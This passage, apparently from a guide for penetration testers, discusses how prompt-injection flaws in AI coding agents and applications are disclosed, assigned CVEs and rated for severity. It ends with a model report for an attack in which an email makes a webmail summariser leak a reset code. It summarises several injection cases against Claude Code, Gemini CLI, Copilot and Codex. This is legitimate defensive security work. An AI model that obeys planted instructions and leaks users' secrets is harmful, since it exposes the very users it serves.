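The CVE identifier also came late. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April and lists no CVE, so a security team that searched only for CVE numbers would have learned of the problem two months later. Snyk credits Dan Lisichkin and Meged, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51788* (2026) credits Devansh Batham and one other person for the CVE. Several people may have reported different parts of the problem, so calling this "Novee's CVE" may be wrong.

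The score depends on the CVSS version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) gives 10.0 (critical) under version 4.0 and 7.8 (high) under version 3. A tester who compares a client's flaw with this one should state which version produced each score.

Accounts of the other identifier, CVE-2026-54316, also differ. Underhill's table lists it for the whole chain of attacks on Claude Code. Mynavi News applies it to one of the three findings, which could expose a key but was hard to exploit because the attacker also had to misuse an outside service. Mynavi's account is more plausible, since a CVE normally identifies a specific vulnerability.

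### Does naming the harness earn an identifier?

Both of these identifiers were assigned to flaws in the harness, as was the older CVE for LangChain, which ran text from a prompt as program code. Testers would benefit from knowing whether this pattern holds generally, and whether a report that names a faulty component is more likely to receive a CVE than one that shows that a model follows instructions from an untrusted source.

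This is plausible because a faulty check has a location, a range of affected versions and a fix, which all fit into a CVE record, while a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions has none of these. In another case, researchers got coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to treat malicious code as safe to run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the researchers acknowledged that their report fell outside the companies' disclosure policies.

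The coding-agent cases include several exceptions, however.

| Finding | What went wrong | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Guan, Claude Code Security Review | The agent obeyed the title of a pull request | None at publication |
| Guan, Gemini CLI Action | The agent obeyed text posing as trusted instructions | None at publication |
| Guan, Copilot agent | A filter left credentials within the agent's reach | None at publication |
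| Novee, Claude Code (three findings) | The harness trusted earlier safety decisions | One of the three |
| Novee, Gemini CLI | The harness failed to enforce a restriction on commands | Covered by the advisory for CVE-2026-12537 |
| Novee, Codex | The agent's instructions file was writable | None reported |

By this count, six of the eight findings concern the harness, and at most two of those six have an identifier. Copilot is the clearest example of a harness flaw without one, because Guan showed GitHub exactly which protection had failed. GitHub runs that agent on its own servers, so customers have no version to update, which might explain why GitHub did not assign a CVE. But users do install particular versions of Claude Code Security Review, and it did not get a CVE either.

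The two findings about obedience have no identifiers, as the hypothesis predicts, but this is very weak support. Two identifiers assigned at random among the eight findings would both go to harness flaws 54% of the time.

The classification is also debatable. Guan's attack on Claude could count as a harness flaw, because Anthropic gave a reviewing agent more tools than it needed and left the keys accessible to it. Guan blames this design more than the model. If the Gemini attack were reclassified for the same reason, no model findings would be left for comparison. Almost any successful injection has both causes, since the model has to follow the injected text and the harness has to let it do something harmful.

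The hypothesis concerns how researchers word their reports to vendors, but most of the public evidence is articles and talks prepared later. Meged may have described the handoffs in the harness as clearly in his original reports as he did in July, or he may have settled on that explanation after seeing which patches the vendors made. Guan's exchange with GitHub is the best evidence on wording, and the change in wording there led to a payment but not to a CVE.

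Vendors can also differ in how they treat the same kind of flaw. According to the headline of 송 (2026), *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, Anthropic defended a remote-execution flaw in Claude Code as working "as designed". If that flaw was one of Novee's findings without a CVE, Anthropic treated two harness flaws in one product differently.

A later discovery allows a cleaner comparison of vendors' responses. In May 2026, researchers at AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check that a plugin was still the version someone had reviewed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR had working exploits for all four and told the vendors in June. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes. Microsoft had not done so by September, and Google discontinued Gemini CLI without fixing it. Because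 the flaw was in ordinary code and had much the same effect in each product, the differences in response must have come largely from the vendors.

Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A researcher has less to present at Black Hat if the vendor rejected the report as mere model behaviour, and all eight findings involve coding agents connected to GitHub. Quarkslab's case can't add to the comparison, because a flaw in one client's own application would not normally receive a CVE, however it was reported.

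A vendor or a bug bounty platform such as HackerOne could test the hypothesis with its private records. It would need every prompt-injection report from a given period, including the rejected ones. People who did not know the outcomes could classify each original submission by whether it named a faulty component. The vendor or platform could then compare how often each kind of submission received an identifier from the same vendor.

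## Disclosure policies, severity ratings and the proof-of-concept report

If a penetration tester traces a weakness to a supplier's product, as can easily happen with an AI application, somebody has to report it under the supplier's disclosure policy. A client who has paid for a test will normally read the report, but the supplier has no obligation to do so and may reject it without trying the attack.

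### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) give the fullest survey of these policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories ranging from model providers to code assistants. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

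Of the 264 vendors, 168 had documents about reporting flaws. The other 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even an email address. About 40% of all the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and another 21 vendors gave only a contact address.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies, although the study's categories add up to 53. Model providers did best, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a disclosure channel. Among data science platforms, 68% had no channel.

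Piao and colleagues call 103 of the vendors "restrictive", but 96 of those are the companies without a channel. The other seven refused AI reports outright, though one of them, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary. Another 115 vendors had a channel and did not mention AI, which doesn't mean they refuse AI reports. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does not mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched one that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. For 49 of those 115 vendors, the bug bounty platform's form lets researchers choose an AI category, but they still can't tell whether the vendor will accept the report.

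The survey ends in August 2025, and more than 15 of the companies had changed their AI rules that year. A tester should therefore check a vendor's current policy rather than rely on the study's classification.

### Fourteen mentions of prompt injection

Piao and colleagues extracted 140 statements from the policies that mention AI, each putting some kind of vulnerability in or out of scope. The table gives five kinds, with Wilson intervals added because each percentage is based on little data.

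| Kind of vulnerability | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% | 70% to 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% | 45% to 88% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% | 27% to 65% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% | 10% to 57% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% | 3% to 51% |

If one vendor changed its position on prompt injection, the 71% would become 64% or 79%. The intervals matter only for generalising to other vendors, since the counts for these companies are what the researchers found.

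At most ten of the 264 AI vendors (under 4%) list prompt injection as in scope, so the more serious mistake would be to read the 71% as the share of vendors that accept reports of it. At most four exclude it by name, and seven refuse AI reports of any kind. The rest either don't say whether it is in scope or have no channel for reports.

Vendors probably do treat prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. If they treated the two alike, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. Google says it rejects jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session, and adds that preventing them completely may be infeasible.

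### Reasons for turning a report away

Eight vendors exclude AI flaws with no demonstrable impact, which Asana words as "no measurable security impact". Seven exclude what they regard as expected behaviour, such as a chatbot giving a silly answer when asked for one. Five exclude results they can't reproduce, four accept the risk because they consider it low, and two argue that they have nothing to patch. One of those two, OpenAI, says model flaws can't be "fixed directly".

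A reporter can address most of these objections, and some vendors' policies explain how. Among the nine vendors that most actively encourage AI reports, Piao and colleagues found five exceptions that allow otherwise excluded reports if they demonstrate harm, and four that allow them if the results are reproducible or come with a strong proof of concept. The travel company Priceline, for example, reviews AI flaws case by case and pays if someone can exploit them "in a meaningful way".

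One policy makes a helpful exception for AI flaws that can be too narrow, because it accepts them only when the model's output changes the state of a victim's account or data. Read literally, this would exclude the theft of a password reset code from the webmail summariser, since the summary changes neither. It would cover the account takeover that follows when the attacker uses the code, so the report should describe that step as well as the leak.

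A vendor's policy is also an imperfect guide to what it will do. Piao and colleagues list GitHub among the vendors that send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel, yet GitHub eventually paid Guan for his attack on Copilot. Anthropic, which they place in the most encouraging group, paid him less. GitHub may have changed its policy between the survey and the payment, but a tester with good evidence still has some reason to submit it despite a discouraging policy.

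### Do policies lag behind research?

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, and with 260 papers from four security conferences. They concluded that vendors may address AI vulnerabilities after researchers have studied them and they have appeared in real incidents.

The study's best example is model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it queries and studying the answers. The first academic attack appeared in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

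For prompt injection, the delay was much shorter. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, and Microsoft (2023) announced a severity table for AI flaws the following August. If the table covered prompt injection from the start, as its current version does, the delay was 11 months. Piao and colleagues date the first policy to mention prompt injection to 2020, when they say Asana published a note on it, but that date is almost certainly wrong because it precedes the name. Their paper also gives the month as March in one place and June in another.

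AI mentions in policies are concentrated in 2023 and 2024, which account for 70% of them, along with 46% of the papers and 45% of the incidents. The papers span only 2020 to 2024, so their share is just six percentage points above the 40% expected if researchers had published at a constant rate.

The policies keep up with the papers in subject matter, since both concentrate on technical attacks. But discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of the incidents, and only 5% of vendors accept reports about them. Some of this mismatch comes from the sources, because security conferences publish work on security, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a quiet theft of data.

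The study supports the narrow claim that vendors usually added AI flaws to their policies after researchers had published them. It can't show that anyone's report had to wait, because a vendor can accept a data leak under its general terms for years before adding the words "prompt injection", as Cursor's patch illustrates. It also can't show that vendors changed their rules because they had read the papers.

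### Special rules, or the same test of harm

The delay matters less if AI flaws don't need their own rules. On one view, a vendor should ask only which security goal an attacker violated. If a stranger can read a customer's invoices, the vendor should fix the problem and pay for the report, whether the stranger used SQL injection or prompt injection.

The survey gives this view some support. When policies described an AI flaw by the goal it violated, such as access to data or authorisation, they put it in scope 91% of the time. Of the 33 bug bounties with public prices, 20 paid for AI flaws on the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most comparable ones, and four paid less. Piao and colleagues also compare chatbots to spell-checkers, whose makers aren't expected to stop them from correcting an abusive letter.

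The 91% is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because a policy that lists "access to other customers' data" covers a harm that few vendors would declare out of scope. The figure doesn't show how those vendors respond to a report that a model followed instructions in a hostile email and leaked the data as a result. Piao and colleagues also tend to count the 82% of vendors without AI rules as supporters of this view, which is a stretch because nearly half of those vendors have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw.

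The opposing view rests on how hard model flaws are to repair. Engineers can rewrite a faulty database query in an afternoon, but retraining a model is slow and may not remove the weakness. OpenAI argues for this reason that model flaws are a poor fit for bug bounties. Many applications also run on another company's model, so a researcher may not know which company should get the report, and the one that receives it may be unable to change the part that failed. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or say whose model they use. They also note that Microsoft and Google, which handle more reports than almost anyone, have both written special rules.

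Jailbreaks are the strongest case for separate treatment. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. One of its authors found tens to hundreds of these in two of four leading models. A universal jailbreak might help a criminal attack a hospital without exposing the vendor's or users' data, so a test based only on whose data leaked would miss it.

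The industry has begun to rate jailbreaks on dedicated scales. Anthropic published an early draft of one when it redeployed its model Claude Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since proposed another. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum's scale rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Capability matters most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating however simple it is. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

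*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty 0DIN, already gives a formula for scoring jailbreaks. It bases 25% of the score on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the share of subjects the jailbreak works on, and 30% on the quality of the answers. In its example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95 out of 10. None of these inputs measures whose data an attacker could reach. A flaw in one company's webmail would score low on the first two no matter how many reset codes it leaked.

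The security goal is therefore the better basis for deciding whether to accept a prompt-injection report. The special features of AI matter more in deciding what evidence to request. A vendor could judge the webmail leak by the same standard as any other data theft and still have its staff replay the attack 20 times before calling it irreproducible. The vendors that reject an attack because it sometimes fails are applying a rule of evidence that suits ordinary software.

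### Where CVSS fits badly

Vendors that accept a report then have to decide how serious the flaw is, and many start with CVSS. Its base score combines how hard the flaw is to exploit with the damage it could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

CVSS has no field for a measured success rate. Version 4.0 records whether an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as two processes running in a certain order. But this metric has only two values, so a prompt-injection email that works 5% of the time and one that works 70% of the time can get the same score.

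That is less of a defect than it seems, because an attacker who can send 20 emails has a good chance of succeeding with either, provided the attempts are independent. The success rate matters more when the attacker gets only one try, or when each failure could alert somebody. Reporting the rate beside the severity score, along with the number of attempts, is more useful than making it a small adjustment within the score.

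The dependence on permissions causes more trouble, because the same injected sentence could spoil a summary in one application and send out every invoice in another. Anyone who publishes a CVSS score for a shared library has to guess how customers will use it. A penetration tester, by contrast, tests one installation and can check its permissions, and CVSS has environmental metrics for adjusting the score to that installation.

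The choice of scheme can affect a threat's severity rating. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to LLM systems with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's older risk-rating method. OWASP's method usually gave higher ratings, including six critical ones, while CVSS gave no critical ratings. This may be partly because CVSS allows only three levels of impact (none, low and high), whereas OWASP's scale runs from 0 to 9.

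*SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, the add-on packages of instructions that agents load. The mean CVSS 4.0 score was 3.57 for prompt injection and 1.84 for data exposure, both in CVSS's low band. A language model used as a judge still marked the data exposure cases as suspicious. This doesn't establish that CVSS was wrong, because the judge could have flagged cases too readily. The means also don't show whether a few cases were severe.

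### Microsoft's severity table

Some vendors name a severity for each kind of attack. That works poorly for prompt injection, which 0DIN rates anywhere from low to high. The current table in Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* separates the cases by what the attacker achieves:

| Result of the prompt injection | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| The attacker takes another user's data, or acts with that user's privileges, and the victim does nothing | Critical |
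| The same, but the victim has to do something, such as click | Important |
| The attacker only influences the model's output | A content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

A tester can answer both of the table's questions (whose data was at risk, and whether the victim had to act) with evidence from an ordinary test. The ratings also follow the distinction between injection and jailbreaking, whichever term the reporter used.

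The second question can be awkward in practice. For example, a webmail user may have to click a button to get a summary, which suggests a rating of "important". But the user would click it anyway, without seeing anything suspicious. If the developer later made summaries appear automatically, the same flaw would become critical without any change to the model. The report should describe exactly what the user does, so readers can revise the rating when the product changes.

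The table excludes extraction of the system prompt, so several of the successes that Liu and colleagues counted in their 2023 study of commercial applications would earn nothing from Microsoft. The company says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit when rating it, but the table gives no thresholds, so a reporter can't know whether a 5% success rate counts as easy.

### The weakness category for prompt injection

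The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, whereas each CVE identifies an individual flaw. Prompt injection has had its own CWE entry since November 2024, after the security company Praetorian submitted it. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, in version 4.19.1 of the catalogue, defines the weakness as an application building its prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside text from the developer's instructions. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates the entry's latest change to 30 April 2026.

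The entry has no severity rating. MITRE describes the consequences as "entirely contextual"; they can be as minor as an embarrassing answer or as serious as an attacker running code on the server. Its advice to repeat each test case several times, and to test again whenever the model or its weights change, is sound. A tester can cite this advice if a developer closes a ticket after replaying an email only once.

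MITRE's advice on fixes is less convincing. It rates cleaning user input as highly effective, but acknowledges in the same entry that a model often has no way to recognise malicious instructions. In one example, the developer protects a secret by telling the model never to repeat it, and MITRE says this significantly reduces the risk. MITRE only later suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt, which would be the better recommendation for a report.

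The category may also be wrong for the webmail test. MITRE notes that a different CWE might suit indirect injection if the root cause is that the application built its prompt from third-party text it should not have trusted. For the summariser, a tester could reasonably name two weaknesses, one in how the application builds the prompt and another in how the page displays the answer. MITRE's examples link CWE-1427 to other entries in this way.

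GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists 19 published vulnerabilities in that category. One of them, from August 2026, let a prompt injection get past the consent check on a command-line tool in Amazon's Strands Agents. The count is a poor estimate of how many CVEs involve prompt injection, because whoever files a CVE can instead categorize it by the final damage, such as code execution.

### OWASP's score for agents

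OWASP has a severity scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. It takes a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current version, 0.8, to 19 March.

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, lasting memory and unpredictable behaviour. If *B* is the base score and *F* the sum of the factors, the result is

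AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

where *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if neither is true. *M* is 1 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose a prompt injection has a base score of 6.0, a working proof of concept and no protection. A summariser that can't act on its own might have factors that add up to 2, which gives a score of 6.8, or medium. An assistant that sends mail without approval and remembers past sessions might have factors that add up to 5.5, which gives 8.1, or high. The gap reflects a real difference between the applications. OWASP sensibly concludes that when most of a score comes from the agent's powers, the client should reduce those powers before trying to repair the underlying flaw.

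An assessor who follows OWASP's instructions counts the agent's tools twice, because the CVSS base score should already include damage to every system the agent can reach. OWASP calls the base score a floor, but the factor for protections can take the result below it. Strong protections multiply the score by 0.67, a value OWASP describes as provisional, so even the worst possible flaw scores 6.7 and cannot be rated high.

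AIVSS also has no input for a success rate. Its factor for unpredictable behaviour measures how much the agent's output varies, and more variation always raises the score. An injection that works 5% of the time is scored the same as one that works 95% of the time.

OWASP warns against averaging these scores or reading much into a decimal point, and that warning applies equally to the CVSS means in *SkillVetBench*. In a penetration test report, Microsoft's two questions and a few sentences of reasons would probably help the client more than any of the formulas. A tester can still add a CVSS score if the client's ticketing system needs one.

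### A model report for the webmail summariser

The finding below reports Capitella's test of the webmail summariser in a form that a vendor would find hard to dismiss. The 20 replays and the server log are invented, because Capitella ran each email once and checked only the text of the summary. The last column gives the reason for rejection that each field is meant to address.

| Field | Entry | Reason for rejection |
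|---|---|---|
| Affected component | The inbox page, which loads images from outside addresses when it displays a summary | Expected behaviour of a model |
| Precondition | The attacker can email the user, who asks for a summary while a valid reset code is in the mailbox | Affects only the attacker's own session |
| Impact | The attacker receives the code and can take over the account it protects | No demonstrable impact |
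| Success rate | 19 of 60 different emails (32%, 95% interval 21% to 44%, or wider because many wordings are related); 14 of 20 replays of one email (70%, interval 48% to 85%) | Not reproducible |
| Versions and date | 23 January 2025; exact model, settings and prompts in the attached rerun record | Not reproducible |
| Evidence | The email, the summary with the encoded code, and the outside server's log of the request | Not reproducible; no demonstrable impact |
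| Severity | High: any outsider can try, the user does nothing unusual, and the result is a stolen account. The code's expiry limits the attack | Low risk |
| Fix | Block outside images in summaries; until then, display summaries as plain text | Not patchable |
| Retest criterion | A tester inserts an outside image link into a summary by hand, and the browser sends no request | Not patchable |

The first field matters most. An entry such as "The page sends data to any address the model writes" identifies a fault that a web developer can find and repair, whereas the recipient may dismiss "The model follows instructions in emails" as normal model behavior. The report should still describe the injection, because a developer might otherwise wonder how a hostile link got into the summary. Guan's exchange with GitHub supports this approach, though it is only one case.

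The attack requires a reset code in the mailbox, which won't always be there, but an attacker can often cause a service to send one by entering the victim's address on its "forgotten password" page. If the tester has confirmed that this works, the report should include it, because the attack then depends much less on luck. If not, the report should leave the restriction as it stands, because a reader who finds one exaggeration will doubt the rest.

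The first success rate is the share of the tester's emails that worked, and the second is how often one of those emails can be expected to work when the developer replays it. With the second rate, the tester should include an instruction to replay the email at least three times before concluding that it fails, or more often if the rate could be near the bottom of its interval. At 48%, the developer would need five replays for a 95% chance of at least one success.

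The fix does not change the model, which is consistent with the advice Help Net Security quotes from OWASP's project leads. It also addresses OpenAI's objection, at least for this flaw. Three of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied ask reporters to propose a remedy, so this field may be required. Some policies also require reporters to disclose whether they used AI to write the report.

The retest has to check whether a request leaves the browser, which the original test did not do. Spikee counted a success whenever the encoded code appeared in the summary. After the client blocks outside images, the model may keep writing the same links at the same rate, and a rerun of the 60 emails with Spikee's check would still show about 32%. A tester who compared only those numbers would report that the fix had failed, even though no browser was sending the code anywhere.

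Blocking images does not stop the model from writing an ordinary link that contains the code, and a user who clicked the link would leak the code. The tester should check for this during the retest and, if it works, report it as a separate finding with a lower severity. Displaying summaries as plain text, without clickable links, would prevent both leaks.
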